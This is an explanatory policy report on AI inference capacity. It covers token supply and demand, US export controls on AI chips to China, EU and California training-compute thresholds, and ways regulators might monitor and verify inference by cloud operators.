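Even when each task becomes cheaper, the world may not have enough chips to do all the tasks people want. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, which make up about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity, could produce. If they all ran Kimi K2.6 at no less than 35 tokens per second per user, they could produce 20 billion output tokens per second for requests with 8,000 input tokens, 6 billion with 25,000 and 500 million with 128,000.

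Epoch AI puts potential demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second, mostly by imagining that every software engineer who uses AI daily does so as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. Supply grows 3.4-fold a year, whereas the total tokens that Google and other providers process have grown about tenfold. If both rates continue, demand catches up after:

years = ln(supply ÷ demand) ÷ ln(10 ÷ 3.4)

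| Input tokens per request | Supply per second | With demand of 200 million | With demand of 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 4.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 3.2 years | 5 months |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 10 months | already exceeded |

The highest demand figure is hard to believe at current prices. It assumes that about 14 million engineers each spend $300 a day, which would total more than $1 trillion over a year of working days. The Apple figure is also a spending limit, so actual use may be much lower.

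The supply of tokens for agents is probably higher than the figure in the bottom row. Epoch AI treats each request as new, so the chips must process all 128,000 input tokens, and this prefill takes most of the arithmetic. For coding agents, 95% or more of the input is already in the cache. Reusing it could let these chips deliver several times as many tokens. The calculation of Apple's demand, by contrast, assumes that 80% of the input comes from the cache.

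Caching also makes token counts a poor measure of growth in demand. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down coding agents' tokens and their cost at Kimi K3's list prices. At the low reasoning setting, cached input makes up 90% of the tokens but only 27% of the cost, while output makes up under 4% of the tokens and 54% of the cost. If a provider's customers switch from short chats to agents, it could report ten times as many tokens while its chips do much less than ten times the work.

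These corrections delay a crunch, but demand may change when tokens get cheaper. Suppose better software doubles each chip's output and the price halves. The provider then needs 50% more chips if customers want three times as many tokens, but 25% fewer if they want only 1.5 times as many. Epoch AI notes that better efficiency can raise or lower demand for compute, since it makes new uses affordable but also lets smaller models replace large ones.

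A shortage would first appear as higher prices, tighter usage limits and slower replies. Anthropic has already reduced quotas at busy times. The pause in Zhu's price index during the first seven months of 2026 is also consistent with a shortage, but it could equally mean that few cheap new models came out. Epoch AI expects companies to reserve the largest models for valuable work such as coding, while everyday users move to smaller models that will soon match today's best.

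### Which gains can recur

Many software improvements, such as adopting continuous batching, can happen only once on a given system. Quantising weights from 16 bits to 4 cuts their size about fourfold, but going from 4 bits to 3 saves only about a quarter of what remains. In 2024, a16z doubted that gains from quantisation would continue at the same pace. Kernels can also get only so much faster, whether people or AI systems write them. At Epoch AI's fitted efficiencies of 65% for arithmetic and 30% for memory bandwidth, perfect software could make arithmetic about 1.5 times as fast and memory reads about 3.3 times as fast.

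Other gains recur but don't accumulate, because each new model starts with immature software. The B200's 1.7-fold gain on DeepSeek V4 Pro took six weeks. A forecaster who compounded four such gains in a year would predict 8.4-fold growth, even though the chips might only be returning to the same efficiency each time.

Improvements in the models themselves can accumulate, because each new design or training method can build on the last. A smaller model that matches an older one needs less computation per token, and a model that reasons more briefly uses fewer tokens per task. These gains have no fixed limit comparable to a chip's memory bandwidth. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of a threefold annual improvement mostly concerns gains of this kind, but it covers less than two years, so whether that rate can continue is unknown.

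Capacity can therefore jump without new chips. Every user of a serving program can install a faster version within days, although on a well-tuned system the gain will rarely exceed the remaining room for improvement. Switching to a better model can raise capacity more. If a new model needs 5 million tokens for a task that took the old one 43 million, and each token takes the same work, the same chips can immediately complete 8.6 times as many tasks.

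An operator can also raise output without any technical advance by making replies slower. At the slow end of the curve from Shan and colleagues, each chip serves about 300 times as many streams as at the fast end. A company that splits its chips evenly between training and inference could also double its inference capacity by moving all its training chips to inference. An operator can make either change at any time, but slowing replies means giving up its fast service, and moving chips delays its next model.

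## Export controls and the measurement of inference capacity

The United States restricts which AI chips companies can export to China. For most of the rules' history, it has based the limits on peak arithmetic speed, but how fast a chip generates tokens often depends more on its memory bandwidth. A chip can therefore fall well below the limits and still generate tokens faster than a banned one.

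### Total processing performance and performance density

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, introduced the controls in October 2022. The first version covered a chip only if it combined high arithmetic speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower links, and sold it in China legally. In October 2023, BIS dropped the limit on link speed and adopted two new measures:

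total processing performance (TPP) = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

An H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

If a chip does twice as many operations per second when the precision is halved, for example from 16 bits to 8, its total processing performance (TPP) stays the same, even though it can produce far more tokens with quantised models. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire notes that comparisons based on TPP miss this advantage of US chips. In late 2025, Huawei's best chips had no native support for 8-bit or 4-bit floating-point numbers.

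The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the 2023 changes were meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones that have the same combined computing power. A small chip has a low TPP, but its performance density can be as high as a large chip's. The H100, a large chip at 814 square millimetres, has a performance density of 19.4.

The 2023 rule restricted any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The limit was lower for denser chips, at 2,400 for a density of at least 1.6 and 1,600 for a density of at least 3.2. Neither TPP nor density includes memory.

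### The H20 compared with the H100 and H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit just under these limits, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. It has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but faster memory. The table uses the manufacturers' ratings, and its last column gives the critical batch size for a dense model with 8-bit weights and short contexts.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Memory | Critical batch size |
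|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 TB/s | 96 GB | 37 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3.35 TB/s | 80 GB | 295 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 TB/s | 141 GB | 206 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,920 | 6.0 TB/s | 256 GB | 218 |

The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's total processing performance (TPP) but only 1.2 times its memory bandwidth. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, describes the H20 as 20% faster than the H100 at inference. The H20's memory bandwidth is also almost exactly 20% higher than the H100's, so the claim applies when memory bandwidth limits inference speed.

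The roofline model shows how quickly this advantage disappears. The next table applies it to a dense model with 30 billion 8-bit weights on a single chip. The speeds are upper limits because the calculation leaves out the KV cache and all delays.

| Work | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode for one user, tokens per second | 133 | 112 | 160 |
| Decode for 256 users, total tokens per second | 4,900 | 28,600 | 33,000 |
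| Prefill, tokens per second | 4,900 | 33,000 | 33,000 |

The H20 generates more tokens per second than the H100 when serving one user, but only about a sixth as many when serving 256, because its arithmetic throughput becomes the limit at 37 users. It keeps its lead up to larger batch sizes with mixture-of-experts (MoE) models and large KV caches.

Even a little prefill can cancel the H20's advantage. If a job alternates between memory-limited and arithmetic-limited work, the H20 finishes it sooner than an H100 at rated speeds only if the arithmetic-limited work takes up less than about 3% of the H100's time. At 20%, the H20 takes twice as long as the H100. An operator can avoid much of this slowdown by using H20s only for decode, or for coding agents, whose input is mostly cached.

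Training performance depends mostly on arithmetic speed, which is low on the H20, so the chip is poorly suited to conventional training. But reinforcement learning and the production of synthetic training data both require models to generate large amounts of text. IFP argues that this has made inference chips important for developing frontier models.

### From memory controls to the January 2026 rule

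In December 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the controls. The new rules took effect on 2 December, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, but compliance for some items was delayed until the end of the month. The rules covered memory sold separately, but a finished chip such as the H20 could still go to China with the same kind of memory attached. IFP reports that the plans had leaked nearly six months earlier, which gave Huawei time to stockpile a year's supply.

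By April 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for more than $16 billion. IFP urged the US government to block the order under an existing ban on exports for supercomputers. IFP calculated that the ban covered any cluster of more than about 2,700 H20s. Soon afterwards, Nvidia disclosed that the government now required a licence to export the H20. The requirement also covered other chips with the same memory or link bandwidth, which made memory bandwidth a criterion for controlling finished chips.

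The government reversed this decision within months. In July 2025, Nvidia said the government had assured it that the licences would be granted. On 8 December, President Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the formal rule, took effect on 15 January 2026. It replaces a presumption that BIS will refuse a licence with case-by-case review for chips that have both a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. The AMD MI325X falls just within both limits.

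McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* joins the two limits with "or", but the legal text and the introduction to the rule both use "and". The difference matters most for specialised chips. Because the rule requires a chip to meet both limits, a decode chip with little arithmetic and extremely fast memory does not qualify, and neither does a prefill chip with the opposite design. Both would qualify if meeting either limit were enough.

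The rule also caps export volume. Its introductory text limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to 50% of the number shipped to customers in the United States, while the legal text applies the same percentage to total TPP. The two versions allow the same number of identical chips, and neither accounts for memory.

An independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment to confirm the chip's total processing performance (TPP), memory bandwidth, link bandwidth and memory capacity. The rule sets no limit on link bandwidth or memory capacity, although memory capacity determines how many users' KV caches fit on a chip. It also allows the H200 to carry HBM3e memory, which companies cannot freely export to China on its own.

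### Deliveries and the position in November 2026

A US licence alone doesn't get a chip into China, because Beijing also controls imports. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), a Reuters report from August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that US licences allowed each company up to 100,000, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

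Another Reuters story, published by CNA as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, reports that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November. Several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, and small quantities had arrived through intermediaries. Chinese officials reportedly planned to approve fewer than 200,000 in total for training and wanted companies to use domestic chips for inference.

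On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping H200s and related licensed chips to China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports $2.4 billion in sales of these chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That figure is hard to reconcile with the reported Hong Kong stockpile of 600,000 chips, because if Nvidia had sold them all in that quarter, the average price would have been $4,000, far too low for an H200. Nvidia may have recorded most of the sales in other quarters or not at all, or Reuters' anonymous sources may have overestimated the stockpile.

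Nvidia gave no reason for halting AI chip shipments to China and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The US licensing policy for the H20 and H200 remained in force, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*.

Two days later, a new rule on remote access took effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. That equals about 758 H200s or 333 B200s. The H200s would have 36% more total memory bandwidth than the B200s, so an operator that wants to serve as many tokens as possible under the limit may do better with the older H200. The rule covers only chips in the main restricted category, which by IFP's classification excludes the H20.

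### How much capacity would exports add?

Most estimates of the January rule's effect start with the cap. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), uses Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million H100- and H200-generation chips by the end of 2025. CNAS assumes that about 2 million of these were H200s, adds AMD's MI325X, and assigns 85% of the total to US customers. The cap is half of that US share, equivalent to about 890,000 H200s. If BIS approved every type of chip the rule allows, the total would be 2.3 million.

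For comparison, CNAS expects China's own factories to produce the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026. This is the average of two forecasts. SemiAnalysis expected 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, while Bloomberg expected 600,000, plus 100,000 of a stronger model. CNAS converts the chips to H200 equivalents by total processing performance (TPP), and its result implies that a 910C counts as about 0.76 of an H200.

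On paper, the 910C has 76% of the H100's TPP and 96% of its memory bandwidth, but it seems to do worse than that in real use. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that it performs 60% as well as an H100, although the appendix to the same article compares it with an H200. IFP gives the same 60% for inference, which would make the 910C about half as fast as an H20. If the 60% is right, immature software or poor reliability probably accounts for much of the shortfall. However, a single percentage can't describe every model and speed, and software for Ascend chips has improved since then.

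The table compares exports at the full cap with China's production under the two forecasts, and shows how the result changes with the choice of measure. It assumes that all the exports are H200s and that both Huawei chips have 3.2 TB per second of bandwidth.

| Measure | Exports ÷ production, SemiAnalysis forecast | Exports ÷ production, Bloomberg forecast |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.5 | 1.9 |
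| TPP, with the 910C at 60% of an H200 | 4.9 | 1.9 |

Uncertainty about Huawei's production matters much more than whether capacity is measured in operations or bandwidth. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* reports that exports at the cap would raise China's processing power by over 250% relative to its projected 2026 baseline, and by more for inference once memory is included. The table shows a difference in the same direction.

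McGuire also arrives at 250%, for exports of 1 million H200s. But in an earlier article, McGuire assumed that Huawei would make 1 million chips in 2026, or 2 million in an aggressive scenario. If all of them were 910Cs, exports at CNAS' cap would add only about 120%, or about 60% in the aggressive scenario. McGuire also warned in that article that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make in any one year until 2028 or 2029. That volume is more than three times the cap BIS later set.

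Counting only operations makes Chinese companies' 2025 order of 1.3 million H20s look minor. Those chips had the total processing performance (TPP) of 194,000 H100s but the memory bandwidth of 1.55 million. They had more bandwidth than all 890,000 H200s allowed under the 2026 cap, with less than a quarter of the TPP.

Huawei also looks somewhat stronger when measured by memory bandwidth. McGuire finds the best US chips about five times as powerful as Huawei's by TPP, but a GB300 has only 2.5 times the memory bandwidth of a 910C. In the aggressive scenario for 2025, Huawei produced about 5% of Nvidia's total computing power, but the figure would be about 8% if measured by bandwidth. McGuire also treats Huawei's 2026 chips as a step backwards because their TPP is lower, but Huawei's roadmap lists one of them, the Ascend 950DT, with 4 TB per second of bandwidth, 25% more than the 910C.

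Estimates of inference capacity are least stable when expressed as numbers of users, because they depend on how many tokens each person uses. IAPS calculates that DeepSeek could serve over 800 million users a month with 100,000 H200s. On the day for which DeepSeek published service data, each H800 produced about 93 million output tokens. At that rate, 100,000 chips could give each of 800 million people about 12,000 output tokens a day, which is plenty for a chatbot. If each person used a million tokens a day, as Epoch AI estimates for Meta's employees, the same chips could serve about 9 million people.

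None of these scenarios describes 2026. If each of the ten Chinese companies with US approval had received 10,000 H200s, the 100,000 chips would have added about 26% to CNAS' estimate of domestic production. Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad would add an unknown amount. CNA also reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the rules. If each card had a quarter of an H200's bandwidth, 3 million of them would match the total bandwidth of 750,000 H200s, though slow links between the cards would make it hard to run large models on them.

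### The case against the controls

Critics of the controls point first to lost sales. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued in May 2025 that restricting the H20 went too far (ITIF, 2025). Nvidia had reported a $5.5 billion cost from the restriction, and ITIF expected Chinese competitors to take the lost sales. ITIF also described the H20 as comparable to the H100, but the two chips are comparable only in memory, not in arithmetic speed.

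The size of the loss depends on whether Nvidia can sell its output elsewhere. IFP argues that it can, because manufacturing capacity limits its sales and every chip made for China replaces one for another buyer. That argument is stronger for future production than for finished H20s, which few customers outside China would want. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the remote-access rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue in the following year. Kress expected no effect on total revenue because of the backlog of orders for newer chips.

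A second objection is that a ban weakens American influence over Chinese developers. Those who use Nvidia chips write software for CUDA, and a ban gives them a reason to write it for Huawei's chips instead. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, similarly defended the H200 policy by arguing that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. ITIF (2025) argued in December that the American ban had been giving China what it wanted, because the Chinese government would rather companies buy domestic chips, even if they are worse.

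Beijing's behaviour since then supports ITIF's account of its motives. McGuire thought China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic, but in November 2026 Beijing still withheld approval for large imports of the much better H200. This also weakens the case for selling chips to keep influence, because if Beijing limits imports to protect domestic manufacturers, they will have a large protected market whatever Washington allows. But Chinese companies clearly want the chips. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial market, three times the price a year earlier.

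Better software also lets a country get more from a restricted stock of chips. If China had 1 million chips and gained as much from software as the B200 did on DeepSeek V4 Pro in six weeks, it would produce as many tokens as 1.7 million chips had before. Chinese companies have a strong reason to look for such gains, but DeepSeek publishes much of its work, and vLLM and SGLang are open source, so American operators benefit too. Shared software gains leave the ratio between the two countries' capacity roughly unchanged, but they undermine a policy that aims to keep China below a fixed level of capability, because China would need fewer chips to reach it.

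Some supporters of strict controls also oppose the January rule because they doubt anyone can enforce it. CNAS argues that a Chinese buyer could redirect the chips or rent them to the military over the cloud without the exporter's knowledge. McGuire adds that while memory is scarce, exporters can't credibly promise that sales to China won't affect American buyers. The rule might block nearly all exports if applied strictly, but it would control little beyond the number of chips if applied loosely.

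### Could the law measure tokens instead?

A limit on benchmarked tokens per second would measure inference directly, but benchmark results change too quickly to serve as a legal test. Suppose the law had restricted chips that produce more than 1,000 tokens per second on DeepSeek V4 Pro. AMD's MI355X was far below that limit just after the model's release, but by day 26 it reached more than twice the limit. An exporter could have shipped the chips legally in the first week, and a software update would have put them over the limit after they arrived.

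The result would also depend on the operating point chosen for the test. Because manufacturers write much of the software, a company that wanted to export a chip could hold back a good kernel until after the test.

If BIS fixed the model, the software version and the speed, the test would be repeatable but outdated within months, and a new chip with no working software would appear harmless. An exporter needs to know before shipping whether a chip is legal to export, and the chip may stay in use for five years or more. Exporters can use TPP and memory bandwidth to determine this because both change very little after manufacture.

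IFP proposed two ways to cover inference with fixed properties of this kind. The first would restrict any data-centre chip packaged with memory that is already controlled on its own. This would reuse existing definitions but miss chips that use ordinary graphics memory. The second was a limit on memory bandwidth, which BIS adopted in a looser form in January 2026. The rule's definition counts graphics memory as well as HBM.

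BIS could also calculate a theoretical token rate from a chip's ratings, as in the 30-billion-parameter example. The result would depend on the chosen workload but not on software updates. The H20 ranks above the H100 when serving one user and far below it when serving 256. If BIS set separate limits on arithmetic, bandwidth, memory capacity and links, it would not have to choose a single workload, and the laboratories already test all four.

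Benchmarks would still help BIS decide where to set those limits. If they showed that a chip just under a limit served agents much better than its ratings suggested, BIS could lower the limit for later shipments, although it could not recall the chips already in China.

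## Compute thresholds and the monitoring of inference

Export controls apply to chips before anyone has run a model on them. Laws on models often start from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model.

### What the thresholds count

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*, text of 27 July 2026). Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from attackers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

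The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this estimate for a large dense model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Two of the six operations are for the forward pass, the same calculation a model does in inference. The other four are for the backward pass, which determines how to change the weights. If the formula uses active parameters for an MoE model, training one the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro would reach 10^25 operations after about 34 trillion tokens. All operations count equally, whether the numbers have 16 bits or 4.

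California's SB 53 sets a threshold of 10^26 operations and came into force on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building*. The table compares the EU guidelines with the law's text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

| Use of computing | EU guidelines | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Counted | Counted |
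| Reinforcement learning | Not named, but the general rule seems to cover it | Counted |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counted, including discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Training a reward model, which scores answers | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Training the parent model in distillation | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Answering users | Not counted | Not counted |

As a general rule, the EU guidelines count all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities. That should include the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, but the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. In California, it is unclear whether computing used to generate synthetic data counts. A developer that used 4 × 10^25 operations to generate data and 7 × 10^25 to train on it would exceed the state's threshold only if the operations used to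 generate the data count.

Neither law measures how many copies of a model run after release, how long each one reasons or what that costs. Serving a model can soon take more operations than training it did. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, assumes that a GPT-4-level model is typically trained on 10 trillion tokens. Processing a token in inference takes about a third as many operations as training on one, so serving the model takes as many operations as pre-training after about 30 trillion tokens. In February 2025, DeepSeek processed about 434 billion tokens a day, excluding cached input. At that rate, it would reach 30 trillion in about ten weeks.

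### Inference inside training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The chips generate these attempts with the same prefill and decode steps they use to serve customers.

Suppose a developer trains once on every token the model generates. Generation then accounts for 2 of every 8 operations, but it can take most of the time because decoding uses so little of the chips' arithmetic capacity. If generation runs at 5% of the chips' peak speed and the weight updates run at 40%, generation takes 40 units of time and the updates take 15. Serving software that doubles the speed of generation would cut the total from 55 units to 35, so the same chips would finish about 1.6 times as much training in the same time. Developers mostly keep the real proportions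 secret. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) note in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, that DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models to have shared details of how it divides its computing.

Faster software can raise the official count of operations. In the earlier example, speculative decoding with three draft tokens produces the same output in less time than plain decoding, but uses about 36% more operations per token.

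Synthetic data makes training and inference compute even harder to separate. In an example from the guidelines, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. If the generating model is the same size as the one being trained, generation takes 200 units of compute and training takes 60, so inference makes up 77% of this "training compute".

AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, shows how much search during inference can improve performance. The program ran its neural network thousands of times to search for each move, then trained the network to predict the result of the search. Without search, the finished network had an Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, of 3,055, about the level of a human professional. With search, the same network reached 5,185, far above any human, with no additional training compute.

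### Ord's argument and the case for a first filter

Ord argues that developers could get around training thresholds by letting smaller models reason for longer. He suggests, as a rule of thumb, that each tenfold increase in inference compute is equivalent to a roughly fivefold (10^0.7) increase in pre-training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would then perform like one trained with nearly 10^27.

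The rule is rough, and Ord acknowledges that many methods stop improving beyond a certain amount of inference. The rule also works best on problems whose answers a program can check. Ord was writing when anonymous reports suggested that larger pre-training runs no longer produced worthwhile gains, but some developers, including Moonshot with Kimi K3, have kept building larger models.

Long reasoning also limits how widely a company can use a model. If each task needs 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. Better serving software lets those chips handle more tasks without any change in training compute.

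Ord proposes a lower threshold for models trained to benefit from long reasoning, but notes that this would complicate the rules. A threshold that included inference would depend on how people use a model, so the same weights could be legal for one customer and restricted for another. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that the EU threshold may miss the real source of a reasoning model's abilities unless regulators interpret training compute very broadly. The Commission later moved partway towards such an interpretation by deciding to count the compute used to generate private synthetic data.

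Supporters of thresholds meant them as a first filter before closer scrutiny, not as a precise measure of risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, is the standard defence of this use. Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, add that developers can estimate training compute before they start, and that outsiders can potentially check it without seeing trade secrets. Capability tests, by contrast, need a finished or nearly finished model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also argues that tests cannot cover every possible danger, so regulators should use them to adjust the threshold rather than replace it.

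The compute threshold needs adjustment to remain a useful filter. Erben and colleagues suggest that it cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models, but *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. As of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to raising its threshold (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

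### Two models with equal training compute

Suppose one developer trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens, and another trains one with a trillion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens. Both training runs use about 2 × 10^25 operations. The smaller model costs $1 per million output tokens to run, and the larger one costs $10. Assume each model solves 20% of a set of hard programming problems with one 100,000-token attempt at each.

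For $1 per problem, the large model gets one attempt and the small one gets ten. If the attempts are independent and a program can recognise a correct solution, the small model solves:

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

Real attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the true figure would be lower. Still, these models have very different abilities at the same price, and the small one could also do ten times as much work on the same budget.

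The EU threshold works as a filter here because both models exceed it. But they would get the same score on a capability test that allows one attempt per problem. Testers would have to set the budget in money or try several amounts of inference to find the difference. Their results could also go out of date. If new software made the large model ten times cheaper to run, it too could make ten attempts for $1, with the same weights and training compute as before.

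The filter fails if the small model's developer stops training at 13 trillion tokens, because training then takes 7.8 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. By Ord's rule, ten times the inference could make up for the shorter training. The Commission could still designate such a model individually, and *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes a way to account for how widely people use it.

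### Reports from cloud companies and checks on customers

To learn what happens after training, regulators would have to monitor inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict it and finds commercial technology in use for 15 of them. Ansari assigned the ratings, and a second person who checked seven of them gave the same rating to five. A high rating means only that the basic technology exists, and that technology may not work against a company or government that wants to cheat.

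Under one proposal, cloud companies would keep records for regulators. They could report chip-hours and power for customers who rent chips, and tokens for customers who use a hosted model. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon already count tokens for each request, with separate counts for cached input and reasoning.

Software changes how much inference all these figures represent. Suppose customers had to report any use of more than a million B200 chip-hours a month. With DeepSeek V4 Pro at 50 tokens per second per user, a million chip-hours would have produced 2.3 trillion output tokens at the release-day rate and 3.9 trillion six weeks later. The output from a given amount of power changes in the same way. A limit in tokens avoids this problem, but it allows more work when models use fewer tokens to reason. With the token saving from o4-mini to GPT-5.2 on mathematics problems, the same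 limit would allow 8.6 times as much work.

Another proposal would require cloud companies to check who their customers are, as banks do. An observer could then link tokens and spending to a person or company. Making that link is easier for training, where a few large customers run long jobs, than for inference, where programs send huge numbers of small requests. A customer could also spread the work over many accounts or run an open model on privately owned chips.

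Spending limits need regular revision too. If companies had to investigate customers who spend over $100,000 a month, and the price of a given result fell 5.3-fold a year, a customer just below the limit could after a year buy about what $530,000 buys today.

### Telling one kind of work from another

Workload classification would let regulators know whether chips are training a model, serving a chatbot or running agents. For mixture-of-experts models, Ansari suggests recording which experts the router selects, because the pattern may differ between tasks such as coding and recalling facts. None of the companies in the study offers these records to customers, but Ansari expects they could do so within two or three years.

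Each new model has different experts, so regulators would have to learn its patterns from scratch. Faster serving software could increase the number of tokens processed without changing the patterns, so the patterns are a better indicator of the type of work than of its amount.

An outside observer could instead look at power and network traffic. Heavy traffic between chips might once have suggested training, but wide expert parallelism also produces it during inference. Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from inference because it generates tokens much as a public service does. Ansari rates power monitoring for individual requests as speculative, since no company in the study provides it.

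### Verification under an international agreement

Countries that agreed to limit inference would need evidence that the others were complying. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing rules rely on developers' own figures for training compute, with no independent technical check. Inspectors could monitor inference by counting chips and measuring a site's power. But Ord points out that a company can spread inference over many sites more easily than training, so inspecting only the largest data centres would miss some of it.

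Inspectors could also check which programs the chips run. Some chips have a protected mode that produces a signed record of the software and model in use. Nvidia's H100 and B200 support this, but none of the companies Ansari studied offers it through its model service. A mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer would be stronger, but it probably needs 5 to 10 more years of research. Ansari finds no method adequate against a technically advanced state determined to evade it.

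Under a limit on chips, each country could still increase its output by using better software. Allowing only approved software versions would prevent this, but inspectors would then have to review every update, including fixes for bugs that corrupt a model's answers.

Inspectors might also rerun a sample of requests to check that an operator used the declared model. A different batch size can change how numbers are rounded, and this can change the output text, so a small mismatch would not prove cheating.

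### What regulators would need from operators

With enough information from operators, a regulator could estimate effective inference compute as completed work:

successful tasks = chips × hours × 3,600 × share of capacity used × output tokens per second per chip × success rate ÷ output tokens per attempt

Suppose an operator has 100,000 chips available for 700 hours in a month and uses half their capacity. At 1,000 tokens per second per chip, 100,000 tokens per attempt and a 50% success rate, the chips complete 630 million tasks. Operators would also have to report the model, its precision and the type of task.

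Chip counts alone are a poor basis for this estimate. The table uses examples from earlier sections to show how much the other figures can vary.

| Missing information | Possible difference in the estimate |
|---|---|
| Speed promised to each user | 30-fold, between 25 and 260 tokens per second |
| Tokens needed for each task | 8.6-fold, between o4-mini and GPT-5.2 |
| Share of capacity used | 2.5-fold, between 40% and 100% |
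| Software version | 1.7-fold, over six weeks on B200s |

If a regulator knew none of these, the highest and lowest estimates could differ by a factor of about 1,100. Operators would also need to report new and cached input separately, and say how many chips they use for customers, for research and for training. Annual reports would be too infrequent to catch a gain that takes six weeks.

Regulators could check some of this without reading users' text. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing two independent estimates of training compute, and a similar comparison would work for inference. For example, DeepSeek's published token counts matched its reported server speeds and hours. A company could still falsify all its figures consistently, so regulators would need occasional access to billing records or the machines.

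Operators have commercial reasons to object to disclosing their throughput, chip numbers and spare capacity. Competitors could use these figures to estimate an operator's costs and how far that operator could cut prices. California's law offers a partial precedent for protecting such information. Large developers send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. They can remove trade secrets from documents they publish, but must keep the full versions for five years.

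Monthly totals raise fewer privacy concerns than customer checks and workload classification, which require data on individual accounts or requests. Ansari notes that monitoring each request intrudes on users far more than monitoring a training run. Deleting records protects users but makes later audits harder. OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days and lets some customers opt out of storage, so an inspector who arrived after three months might find only the totals.
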